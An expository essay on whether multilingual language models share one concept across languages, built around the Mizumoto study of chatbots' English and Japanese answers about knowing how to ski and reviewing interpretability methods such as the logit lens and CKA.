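# Internal Representation, Output and Meaning in Multilingual Language Models

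## The question, and how a language model gets from input to answer

A multilingual language model is a computer program that takes in text in any of several languages and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude run on models of this kind. Researchers can study how such a model handles a concept by looking at its answers and at the numbers it computes to produce them. A model may compute very similar numbers for an English question and its Japanese translation and still give opposite answers. It is then unclear what, if anything, determines the meaning of the model's words. Philosophers of language and computer scientists approach this question differently.

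The working example is Tom, a student who has never skied. Before a ski trip with friends, he reads a beginner's book from cover to cover and watches skiing videos over and over. Does he know how to ski? In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots this question between June and September 2024. Microsoft's Copilot answered no in all five English trials and yes in all five Japanese trials, which used a translation Copilot itself had made. Ordinary speakers of the two languages differ in the same direction. In *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Linguistic Variance*, Mizumoto (2024) found that 19% of English speakers and 68% of Japanese speakers say Tom knows how to ski.

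Mizumoto and colleagues suggest that Copilot's differing answers about Tom need not be a mistake, though they look like one to anyone who expects the same verdict in every language. Suppose a model has a single representation of knowing how, shared by English and Japanese, but its last stages produce different answers in the two languages. Such a model, they write, may count as following local linguistic norms "despite its dispositions to do otherwise". Their reason is that meaning is normative, a matter of how one ought to use a word, so what goes on inside the word's user matters much less.

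The suggestion is conditional, and Mizumoto and colleagues doubt that present models have a language-neutral representation at all, because the processing in the middle of a model seems to lean towards English. They studied only Copilot's answers, not its internal processing, on the ground that answers can match without a shared representation and differ despite one. Whether the situation they imagine can arise, and where in a model to look for it, depends on how language models work.

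### From text to hidden states

Nearly all large language models are transformers, the standard architecture according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Before a transformer processes the question about Tom, a separate routine splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or special characters. The model stores a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token it can handle, and it starts by replacing each token in the text with its vector. English and Japanese share few tokens, so the two versions of the question look almost entirely different at this point.

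The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes the two parts of a layer. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "ski" can include information from "never" twenty words earlier. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron processes each position separately. The vector that a layer computes for one position is called a hidden state. In a chatbot's model, a position cannot receive information from later positions, so only a hidden state at the last position can include information from the whole question.

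*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) uses Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. If Tom's story and the question come to 100 tokens, that model computes 1,600 hidden states, or more than three million numbers, before it outputs its first word.

Few of those numbers individually stand for something a person could name. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a single neuron typically serves many unrelated functions. They therefore train a second, more readable model to imitate the first and look in it for "features", patterns that become active for, say, smallness or French text. They report that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Researchers have to use patterns like these to infer concept representations, which are internal states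 that each stand for the same thing whichever word or language expresses it.

### From hidden states to a yes or a no

A "head", as the course page *Language Modeling Head* defines it, is extra circuitry that sits on top of the basic transformer and adapts it to a job. The job of the output head is to choose the next token. It takes the last layer's hidden state at the last position, call it h, and multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result, z = Wh, contains one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

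pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random as it increases. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. Because the draw is random, Mizumoto and colleagues asked each question at least five times, each time in a new chat.

The matrix W is the same for every language. If the English and Japanese questions about Tom led to exactly the same h, the model would assign the same probabilities to the same tokens and would answer one of the two people in the wrong language. So the last hidden state has to differ between the languages even when the verdict on Tom is the same, since "No" and "いいえ" are different tokens. In Copilot's case, the verdict changed along with the language, and that change needs explaining.

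### Pretraining, fine-tuning and task heads

An algorithm sets the numbers in W and in the layers during pretraining. Developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers a little at a time so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. According to Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the model develops its own strategies in this process, and the developers do not understand most of them. Pretraining does not separately teach what "know how" means, so the model can pick up any difference between English and Japanese usage only from the texts.

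Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as worked examples of one task or replies that human raters preferred. Developers also call this stage post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international report of that name, notes that gains in capability increasingly come from it. Fine-tuning may matter to the ski case. In 2024 Copilot and ChatGPT ran on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, yet ChatGPT answered no about Tom in both languages. Mizumoto and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning choices of Microsoft and OpenAI. They inferred this from outputs alone, and hidden instructions that a product adds to every question could also have caused the difference.

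A developer who wants a label instead of text can replace the output head with a task head. Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, did this with four encoders, models that read a whole text at once and do not write replies. One task was to classify how two sentences relate logically. They fine-tuned each model on English examples and tested it in Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. For that task, the head maps a single hidden state, from the first token in the last layer, to a label. A chatbot writes "yes" through its output head, so when Mizumoto and colleagues mention a task head, the corresponding part of Copilot is the output head.

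### Where the shared states sit

Mizumoto and colleagues place the supposed common representation in "a penultimate layer", citing Gaschi and colleagues for this location. If the output head counts as the final layer, the penultimate layer is the last hidden layer, which is layer 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. Gaschi and colleagues count only hidden layers and mean the second-to-last of them, which would be layer 15.

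Gaschi and colleagues tested whether a word's nearest neighbour among the hidden states was its translation, and then how closely success on this test correlated with a model's ability to transfer a skill from English to another language. For the sentence task, after fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.92 at the second-to-last layer and 0.82 at the last. An older paper on encoders, *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (2020), also found the last layer less language-neutral than the one before it. Gaschi and colleagues confined their main comparison to these two layers because their models differed in depth, so their result favours the second-to-last layer over the last but doesn't show that languages have more in common there than at any other layer.

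Studies of models that write text usually find that place earlier. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on a paragraph with those active on its translation, and found the greatest overlap in the middle of the model, with language-specific features at both ends. According to *When Meanings Meet* (2026), recent work describes three stages: the model maps the input language into a shared concept space, processes the concepts there, and maps the result into the output language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examined about fifteen languages in Llama 3.2 1B. It found features shared by nine or more of them mostly in the early to middle layers, and features specific to one language mostly in the middle to late layers.

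The middle layers are less language-specific than the first and last layers, but they still carry information about which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn trained a simple classifier to identify the language of a sentence from the hidden states of one layer at a time, for over 200 languages. It scored 0.88 out of 1 in the middle of the model, nearly as high as its 0.91 in the first layer. They tested one small model, and they allow that the same layers may also contain language-neutral concepts.

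The language transition is the change in the last layers from shared states to states specific to the language being written. If Copilot had a common representation of knowing how, it was most likely somewhere in the middle layers, with several more layers between it and the answer. English and Japanese could therefore diverge over more layers than the phrase "final layer and/or the task head" suggests.

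### Dispositions, norms and three things called meaning

A disposition is what a system would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions arise. A glass that sits in a cupboard for fifty years still has the disposition to break if it falls on stone.

A linguistic norm is a standard for whether an expression is used correctly. A local norm applies among the speakers of one language or community. A remark about Tom could therefore be correct in Osaka even if its accepted translation is incorrect in Ohio.

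Copilot evidently had a disposition to answer yes when the ski question came in Japanese, since it did so five times in a row. Under these definitions, the dispositions in the phrase "despite its dispositions to do otherwise" must therefore belong to something narrower than the whole system, presumably the common representation considered apart from the layers after it.

"Meaning" can refer to at least three different things. First, a sentence has a meaning in a language. "Tom knows how to ski" means the same thing in English no matter who or what produces it. Second, a speaker can mean something different from what the sentence means. If a friend sees Tom fall off the ski lift and says "Tom knows how to ski", he means that Tom can't ski, and listeners understand this because they recognise the intention behind the remark. Third, an inner state can have content, which means that it represents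 something as being a certain way. The friend believes that Tom can't ski, and he would believe it even if he said nothing.

Copilot's Japanese "はい" conveys, in Japanese, that Tom knows how to ski. Whether Copilot meant that, or meant anything, and what its hidden states were about when it produced the word are separate questions. In people the three usually go together, which is why we use one word for all of them, but with Copilot they have to be considered separately. Mizumoto and colleagues speak of "concepts and meanings" together, but an argument from the norms of Japanese might establish what the answer conveys without settling the other two questions.

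### The candidate answers

Suppose a model uses the same representation of knowing how in its middle layers for English and Japanese, but outputs "No" in English and "はい" ("Yes") in Japanese. What does the model mean by its words, and what determines that?

If the answer lies in the model's inner state, then the model has one concept of knowing how, and at least one of its two replies misrepresents it. Mizumoto and colleagues discuss a bolder version, in which models think in a universal inner language and could even settle the matter between English and Japanese speakers. They call this version highly implausible.

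Their own advice is to "focus solely on the responses". If only the output counts, a model that answers as English speakers do in English and as Japanese speakers do in Japanese has two concepts of knowing how, no matter how similar its middle-layer representations are across the two languages.

Another possibility is that the community's usage fixes the meaning. This is a form of semantic externalism, the view that what words mean depends partly on the people who use them and on the world, not only on what is inside the speaker. The Japanese words in Copilot's reply would then mean what they mean among Japanese speakers, even where the reply is wrong.

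Another approach is to start from the whole pattern of what a model does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals when doing so best predicts and explains its activity. An interpreter using this strategy would gather everything Copilot does in both languages, including awkward cases such as the five times it answered no in Japanese about someone who had only studied swimming, and ask which assignment of meanings makes the most sense of it all.

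And there may be nothing to fix. People readily see understanding in a program that only produces fluent text, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect after an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum. Freire and colleagues compare it to seeing faces in clouds and propose the term "linguistic pareidolia". They do not claim that every attribution of a mental state to a machine is mistaken. If every one were, Copilot would have meant nothing by either answer, and the only disagreement about Tom would be between English speakers and Japanese speakers.

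## Knowing how in English and in Japanese

Philosophers care about people like Tom because of an old dispute over skill. In the 1940s Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that something is true. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view in 2001, partly on grammatical grounds. Izumi, Tsugita and Mizumoto set out the grammatical argument in *Knowing How in Japanese*. "Hana knows how to swim" has the same structure as "Hana knows where to buy an Italian newspaper". Knowing where to buy the newspaper is knowing a fact, that she can buy it at a certain place. So knowing how to swim should also be knowing a fact, that she can swim in a certain way.

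This argument draws a conclusion about human minds from English sentences, so it is weaker if other languages describe skill differently. Mizumoto surveyed speakers of English and Japanese to find out whether the two languages differ in this way. He and his colleagues later used his results as the human standard for judging chatbots.

### Tom and Ken

Mizumoto recruited participants through two websites for small paid jobs, Amazon Mechanical Turk for English and Lancers for Japanese. Each participant read one story and answered yes or no. Among those who read about Tom (Ichiro in the Japanese version), 19% of 99 English speakers and 68% of 108 Japanese speakers said that he knows how to ski. With groups this small, the true shares could differ from these by about ten percentage points, but the 95% confidence intervals, 13–28% and 58–76%, are far apart.

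To express the size of the gap, Mizumoto uses the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, which here are the language and the answer. If a and b are the numbers of yes and no answers in Japanese, and c and d the numbers in English, then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Phi (φ) is 0 when the same share of both groups says yes, and 1 when everyone in one group says yes and everyone in the other says no. For Tom, the counts work out at about 73 and 35 in Japanese and 19 and 80 in English, so φ is 0.49. By convention, 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 a large one.

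The other story is about Ken, a tone-deaf schoolboy. His father hires a doctor to operate on Ken while he sleeps so that he will sing well, and nobody tells Ken. Ken then goes to karaoke with friends, sings perfectly to his own surprise, gets applause, and comes to think he is a good singer. Asked whether Ken knows how to sing well, 79% of 98 English speakers said yes, compared with 17% of 103 Japanese speakers (φ = 0.62).

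Tom has studied skiing but can't ski. Ken can sing but has learned nothing about singing. Most English speakers say that Ken knows how to sing and Tom doesn't know how to ski, while most Japanese speakers say the reverse. The choice of Japanese verb did not change this pattern. The figures above are for *shitte-iru*, roughly "know from information and memory". With *wakatte-iru*, roughly "know from perception and understanding", 67% said Tom knows how to ski and 16% said Ken knows how to sing.

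An earlier survey by Mizumoto and two colleagues found the same pattern with smaller gaps (18% against 58% for Tom, and 70% against 22% for Ken). Each participant read eight stories, so one story could affect the answer to the next. Tom's story also ended with a remark that he was athletic and good at sports, which might have led some readers to think he could already ski. Mizumoto later cut the remark and gave each participant only one story, and the gaps grew.

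English speakers seem to use "know how" for ability plus something else, perhaps some awareness or a correct idea of what one is doing. In the earlier survey, some of them judged Ken just after the operation, before he had sung. Only 40% of this group said that he knew how to sing well, though his ability was the same as it was after the applause. *One More Twist* discusses a similar case, in which Irina, a novice skater, is wrong about what a Salchow jump is, but a neurological abnormality makes her land one whenever she tries. The vast majority of participants in a survey judged that she is able to do the jump but doesn't know how to do it.

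### "Should" in Japanese, "can" or "should" in English

Izumi, Tsugita and Mizumoto proposed an explanation before either survey came out. The Japanese sentence closest to the English is *Hana-wa doo oyogu ka sitteiru*, word for word "Hana how swim [question marker] knows". Another common form uses *oyogi-kata*, "swim-way". Mizumoto asked about Tom with the "way" form and about Ken with the "how" form.

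In English, a phrase like "how to swim" can mean either how one can swim or how one should swim. Izumi and colleagues argue that the corresponding Japanese forms have only the "should" meaning, which covers what one ought to do and what one should do to reach some goal.

Part of their evidence is that a Japanese speaker can insert *beki*, "ought", into the sentence about Hana, and it stays natural and becomes more explicit, whereas inserting "can" makes it unacceptable. Other question words behave similarly. "Taro knows where to buy gasoline" is true in English if he knows any place that sells it. The plain Japanese counterpart means that he knows where he should buy it, for example because it is cheaper there. A speaker who means only that Taro knows a place that sells gasoline has to add "can".

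Izumi and colleagues also compare sentences saying that someone knows how to do something but can't do it. Suppose Hana has read three beginner's books about skiing. "Hana knows how to ski, but she is unable to do so" sounds odd in English, but the Japanese equivalents sound fine to them, whatever the activity. English does sometimes allow the combination. For example, a boy who watches his father lift 200 pounds every day may know how to lift 200 pounds without being able to. Whether the combination sounds acceptable in English depends on the activity and the context, which hardly seem to matter in Japanese.

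This proposal explains both stories. In Japanese, Tom counts as knowing how to ski because he has studied how one should ski. Ken doesn't count as knowing how to sing well, however well he sings, because he has never found out how one should sing.

The grammatical evidence consists mostly of the three researchers' own judgements as native speakers, so they also ran a survey, which Mizumoto summarises. They showed 16 sentences to 75 English speakers from Mechanical Turk and to two groups of Japanese undergraduates, one of 74 and one of 75, and asked them to mark the unnatural ones. In one sentence, the speaker claimed to have learned from a book how to swim but admitted to being unable to swim. About 63% of the English speakers marked it as unnatural. Among the Japanese students, 16% marked the "how" version and 3% the "way" version. For a sentence about someone who has heard how to wiggle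 his ears but can't do it yet, the corresponding figures were 76%, 19% and 12%.

The sentences about mental tasks make this result more convincing. In every group, about 80% marked "I know how to spell 'silhouette,' though I can't spell it correctly" as unnatural, and about 40% marked a sentence about solving a puzzle. If Japanese participants were just more reluctant to call a sentence unnatural, they should have marked these less often too. Someone who knows which letters they should write can normally write them, so the difference between "should" and "can" matters only for physical skills, which is where the two languages differ.

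In the same project, the researchers searched the internet for Japanese sentences of this kind about physical abilities such as swimming and found virtually no naturally occurring examples. Japanese speakers use a word for "can" instead, though they do talk about knowing how to write something. The survey participants were therefore judging a phrase that is grammatical and easy to understand but that hardly anyone says unprompted about skiing. Training text would also contain few Japanese examples about sports, so a language model would have to extrapolate from examples about writing or from translated English.

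### Other explanations of the gap

In a cross-linguistic disagreement, speakers of two languages judge the same case in opposite ways solely because their words differ in meaning. The surveys establish that the judgements are opposite, but to show that the difference in meaning is the only cause, one must rule out others.

A sentence can suggest something beyond what it means, which philosophers call a conversational implicature. If someone says "I had some of the cake", listeners assume some is left, though the sentence would still be true if the speaker had eaten it all. Some who think skill is knowledge of facts have said that "know how" in English merely suggests ability in this way. If so, English speakers might have said no about Tom because a yes would have been misleading, even if true.

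Mizumoto replies that there are two effects in opposite directions. An implicature that makes English speakers less willing to say yes could explain their answers about Tom, but it can't explain why they are much more willing than Japanese speakers to say yes about Ken. Explaining both would require two separate strong implicatures, which he finds extremely unlikely.

This is a good argument against anything that simply pushes one group towards yes or no, but a weaker one against a difference in how people understood the question. Suppose "know how" in English has both the "can" meaning and the "should" meaning, as Izumi and colleagues believe, and most American readers took the question to be about whether Tom would be able to ski. This reading alone would lower the yes answers for Tom and raise them for Ken. The result would still partly reflect a difference between the languages, because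 the Japanese sentence lacks the "can" meaning. But English speakers would also have the concept that Japanese speakers were using, and many who said no about Tom might agree that he knows how one should ski. One could check this by asking them in English whether he knows how one should ski.

Philosophers disagree about whether "know how" has two meanings. Bengson and Moffett (2007) ask why some statements about knowing how imply ability and others don't. They reject the explanation that the phrase is ambiguous and argue instead that knowing how to do something requires a reasonable mastery of the concepts involved. If they are right, the reply that both groups share a "should" meaning is harder to defend, and the gap looks more like a difference between two concepts.

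Culture could be another cause. People in Japan may have more faith in books and think that a few days of study would enable Tom to ski. But Mizumoto mentions an unpublished study in which most Japanese participants did not think that a person like Tom had the ability. They apparently believe the same thing about Tom's skiing as Americans do, but describe it differently. Mizumoto adds that he knows of no cultural difference that would predict the results, but this is weaker evidence because few people may have looked for one. He compared two separate populations, and a survey that randomly assigned bilingual people to one language or the other would control for culture much better.

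In the ski survey, the Japanese participants were also older than the English speakers (45 against 39 on average), and a smaller share of them were women (30% against 56%). These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points, and Japanese undergraduates had shown the same tendency in the survey of sentences. The small number of stories is a more serious limitation, because each of the two big effects comes from one story, and Ken's story is strange.

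A difference in meaning is therefore the best explanation of the gap. Mizumoto claims this too, though he doesn't claim to have ruled out culture altogether. It is less certain that the two languages have rival concepts of the same thing. English could instead have two meanings where Japanese has one.

### Correct translations with different truth values

If Izumi and colleagues are right about the Japanese sentence, and "know how to ski" in English requires the ability, then "Tom knows how to ski" is false and its Japanese translation is true. For Ken, the English sentence is true and the translation is false. Mizumoto and colleagues accept that a correct translation can turn a true statement into a false one.

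They support it with a machine translation test, in which the translation service DeepL and ChatGPT-4o translated six English sentences and six types of Japanese construction five times each, then translated the results back. Apart from minor deviations, sentences about knowing how came back as sentences about knowing how. Two professional translators had also approved the wording of the human surveys.

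The test shows how people and machines usually translate the phrase, but it can't show that the usual translation preserves meaning. On the usual view, a correct translation has the same meaning as the original and is therefore true in the same circumstances. By that standard, the evidence that the two phrases differ in meaning is also evidence that the translation is slightly wrong. Suppose a shop is one floor above street level. A Londoner says that it is on the first floor, and a New Yorker says that it isn't. Both are right, because "first floor" means different things in British and American English.

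Izumi and colleagues themselves make observations that could support this objection. They write that the correct Japanese translation of "Hana knows how to swim", in the sense that philosophers argue about, is probably a sentence meaning that she can swim well. They also find a grammatical mismatch. "Hana's father knows how to give birth" is absurd in English because it is about the father giving birth, but the Japanese counterpart can mean that he knows how Hana will give birth.

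Mizumoto and colleagues allow that a translator could find wording that keeps a particular statement true in its context, but they insist on a verb of knowing when the subject is knowledge-how itself. They have a point, because Ryle asked whether skill is a kind of knowledge, and a Japanese translation that mentioned only what people can do would leave out the word he was asking about. So "can" may be the better translation for a ski instructor and "know" for a philosopher, depending on the purpose of the translation.

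In his survey paper, Mizumoto lists several other ways to resist the conclusion and leaves the choice open. One is to say that Japanese speakers are massively mistaken about who knows how to do what, and another is to say that their phrase is not really about knowledge-how. Both answers judge Japanese by English for no obvious reason, and a Japanese philosopher could say the same about English. Another option is pluralism, the view that there are several concepts of knowing how and none of them is the right one. Mizumoto and colleagues favour pluralism in the chatbot paper, where they describe opposed judgements as equally valid.

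The dispute affects what counts as an inconsistency in a language model. A model is cross-linguistically consistent if it gives the same answer to the same question in every language, and folk-consistent if it gives the answer that ordinary speakers of each language give. In Tom's case, a model can't be both if the English and Japanese questions have the same meaning. If their meanings differ, the model can answer no in English and yes in Japanese without contradicting itself.

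### Other concepts and other languages

Mizumoto and colleagues expect the same of other concepts, such as intention, action, truth and knowledge of facts. They cite earlier work by members of their group that reports differences between English and Japanese for knowledge and possibly for truth.

Evidence from more languages is mixed. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) tested whether people in 17 populations across 11 countries, speaking 14 languages, are stricter about saying that someone knows something when a mistake would have serious consequences. Across cultures, they were not stricter when the story fixed the person's evidence, but they were stricter when they had to say how much evidence the person should collect. This uniformity concerns the verb "know", which is also part of "know how", but it covers only the effect of the stakes. Two languages could share that effect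 and still differ in what counts as knowledge.

*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) found that concrete concepts translate more faithfully across languages than abstract ones. This gives some reason to expect words for knowledge to translate less faithfully than words like "dog". It makes differences like the one about Tom less surprising, but it doesn't show which abstract words differ in this way.

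Mizumoto and colleagues used only English and Japanese because they assume that these are extremes and that most other languages lie in between, but they give no survey data to support this. Some languages may not fit on such a scale. Spanish has both *sabe esquiar*, which seems close to the English phrase, and *sabe cómo esquiar*, which seems closer to the Japanese one.

### The chatbots of 2024

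Mizumoto and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3, Copilot and Gemini on these cases. They also questioned GPT-4o, the model behind both ChatGPT and Copilot, directly at two temperatures. The companies have since replaced all of these systems, so the results don't show how current models answer.

The researchers added two new stories, Swimming and Bike, to Ski and Karaoke. In Swimming, as in Ski, someone has studied the activity but can't do it. In Bike, as in Karaoke, someone can do it but has had no training. The researchers asked for only a yes or no. They asked each chatbot five times, then five more times if the first five answers were not all the same. The table gives the number of yes answers out of all trials, with Mizumoto's survey results for comparison.

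| Case and language | People | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3 | Copilot | Gemini | GPT-4o, T = 0.5 | GPT-4o, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski, English | 19% | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Ski, Japanese | 68% | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/10 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Swimming, English | – | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | no answer | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Swimming, Japanese | – | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
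| Karaoke, English | 79% | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 21/100 | 26/100 |
| Karaoke, Japanese | 17% | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Bike, English | – | 0/5 | 2/10 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Bike, Japanese | – | 4/10 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/20 | 12/100 |

Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT and Claude were largely consistent across languages and that only Copilot was largely folk-consistent. Copilot matched the expected human pattern in seven of eight rows, all but the Japanese Swimming case. Gemini followed neither pattern. Its answers about Ken were the exact reverse of people's in both languages.

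Five trials are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A chatbot that says yes 45% of the time will give five noes in a row about once in twenty attempts (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So a score of 0/5 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%, and even 0/20 is compatible with one of up to about 14%. Copilot's difference between the two languages on Ski is better established than its rate in either language. If language made no difference, five yeses and five noes would split perfectly by language in only 2 of 252 possible arrangements.

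A real difference between languages may still have nothing to do with the meaning of "know how". The researchers included three control stories about mental tasks, for which people should answer yes in both languages. In the one about a puzzle, Copilot answered yes all five times in English and no all five times in Japanese, the same split as in Ski but in the opposite direction. When the researchers asked why, its explanation showed that it had completely misunderstood the question. Copilot also treated the reader of swimming books differently from the reader of ski books, though it should have treated them alike if it had picked up the Japanese meaning of knowing how.

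ChatGPT's consistency is not very informative either. Its answer was "no" in nearly every case, including Ken's in English, where 79% of people say yes. A system that applied the English concept in both languages would have answered "yes" about Ken in both.

The paper describes GPT-4o as mostly folk-consistent about Karaoke and Bike, which is fair for Bike. But GPT-4o said yes about Ken in English in only 21 and 26 trials out of 100, so it usually sided with the Japanese majority in both languages. English did raise its share of yes answers, as it does with people. The term "folk-consistent" is also imprecise when people disagree. A third of Japanese speakers say that Tom doesn't know how to ski, and it is unclear whether a folk-consistent model should always give the majority's answer or answer no about a third of the time.

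Mizumoto and colleagues infer the developers' policies from the difference between Copilot and ChatGPT. They grant that this difference could be a by-product of training for other purposes, but think it likely that OpenAI's policy favoured consistency across languages and Microsoft's favoured agreement with ordinary speakers. The evidence for this is weak. Each chatbot made its own Japanese translation of the Ski and Karaoke stories, so Copilot and ChatGPT may have been responding to differently worded texts. OpenAI had already fine-tuned the version of GPT-4o that it offered to programmers, so GPT-4o is not an untouched baseline. The four products also gave four different patterns, so it isn't very surprising that one resembles the human pattern.

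The last experiment makes a policy at Microsoft look even less likely. The researchers told the chatbots that they had given the opposite answer in other chats, and asked for their "real answer". When the conflict was between English and Japanese, Copilot conceded that it had been inconsistent, then resolved the conflict differently from one chat to the next. A product trained to respect each language's usage could have defended its different answers on that basis. Gemini did stand by its different answers three times, always in Japanese, but its reasons were muddled or missed the point. No chatbot defended its different answers when they were to the very same question.

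Mizumoto and colleagues take this to show that chatbots treat disagreement between languages as an error to be removed. But the prompt also included the instruction to "think again", which encourages a retraction whether or not there was a mistake. Their more cautious conclusion, that the systems had no fixed policy on such disagreements, fits the replies better.

Another reason they gave for questioning GPT-4o directly was that if it gave the same answers in both languages, it would likely have a universal representation of knowledge-how in an intermediate layer. It did give the same answers about Ski and Swimming, 80 noes in each language. But they didn't measure GPT-4o's hidden states, and matching answers alone don't establish that the two languages share a representation.

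## What it means for a model to share one concept across languages

To find out whether a model like GPT-4o uses the same representation of knowing how in English and Japanese, researchers have to compare its hidden states across the two languages, or make an internal change based on one language and check whether its answers in the other change too. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers run these tests on models with published weights, mostly small ones.

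### Same answers from separate copies

A model that correctly names Alan Turing's birthplace in English and Hebrew may have stored the fact once for both languages or separately for each. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by editing the weights in a model's middle layers until it gave a particular wrong answer in one language, then asking the same question in other languages. If an edit made in English also produced the wrong answer in Hebrew, the model had been using the same stored fact for both.

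They collected about 35,000 facts in 13 languages, including Japanese, and edited 500 known facts per language. Of the models they tested, BLOOM shared the most between languages with different scripts. When it knew a fact in one such language, it also knew the fact in the other 36% of the time on average, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time. Even if every edit that carried over was to a fact BLOOM knew in both languages, edits carried over for less than a quarter of those facts. Sharing was highest between languages with the same script, such as English and French.

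So consistent answers are weak evidence of a shared representation. But the experiment tests stored facts, not concepts. A model could have single concepts of "birthplace" and "London" for all languages and still have to learn separately in each language that Turing was born there.

### Comparing hidden states

The most direct approach is to run the same texts through a model in two languages and measure how similar the hidden states are. A common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let xᵢ be the hidden state for text i in English and yᵢ the hidden state for its translation, after subtracting each language's average. Then

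Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ · yⱼ

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

K is a table of how similar the model's hidden states are for each pair of English texts, L is the same table for Japanese, and CKA measures how well the two tables match, from 0 to 1. Suppose the texts are a story about Tom, a story about Ken and a bread recipe. CKA will be high if, in each language, the two stories have similar hidden states and the recipe has a different one.

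CKA compares the arrangement of the English states with the arrangement of the Japanese states, and never compares an English state with a Japanese one directly. If the arrangements match, the score can be 1 even when the Japanese states all point in different directions from the English ones. A later layer that extracts information from the English states might then be unable to extract it from the Japanese ones. A high score could also reflect only a shared topic, as with the recipe.

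Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, compared the similarity of a model's hidden states, measured by CKA, with the consistency of its predictions. They took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages, and checked whether the model predicted the same continuation. In a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters (trained numbers), the similarity of the hidden states stayed fairly stable from layer to layer, while agreement between predictions fell steadily for Arabic and Tamil. Ai and colleagues suggest that similar hidden states may be necessary for consistent answers but aren't sufficient.

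### The logit lens

To get a prediction from a middle layer, researchers use the logit lens. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so one can apply the output head's matrix W early, to the state h at layer ℓ:

p = softmax(W h⁽ˡ⁾)

The result shows which token the model would output if it skipped all the remaining layers.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, an early study of this kind, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 translate single words, for example the French "fleur" into Chinese. About 90% of the model's training text was English. In the first half of the layers, the lens showed neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only towards the end. Wendler and colleagues think the model works in an abstract concept space that is closer to English than to other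 languages, rather than first translating into English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences rather than single words. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin sentences, the English equivalent had appeared for 71% of the words written by Gemma 2, trained mainly on English, and 41% of those written by Aya 23, trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Aya and Llama, words such as articles and prepositions seldom did.

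English words in the lens's output don't establish that these models think in English, because the lens can only show a hidden state as a piece of text. Even a state that belonged to no language would appear as some word, and in a model trained mainly on English that word would probably be English. The lens's readings of earlier layers can also be unreliable, especially in the first layers, because, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) explains, training adjusts the output head to read the last layer's states.

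The choice of lens also affects the result. A "tuned lens" adds a trained step that adjusts each state before it reaches the output head. According to *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026), the plain logit lens gives English more weight, while the tuned lens favours the languages of the task. But the tuned lens learns its adjustment by matching the model's final predictions, so it could turn an English-like state into the final language. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason.

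The lens is also harder to apply to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the lens on models that reason in Japanese, and for this reason could only sort tokens into English and non-English. The paper describes the lens as suggestive rather than causal. The lens shows which word a hidden state resembles, but the later layers may not use that resemblance.

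### Activation patching

Activation patching tests what information the later layers use. A researcher runs a model on one prompt and saves a hidden state, then runs the model on another prompt and substitutes the saved state at the corresponding place. If the output changes, the saved state contained something that the later layers can use.

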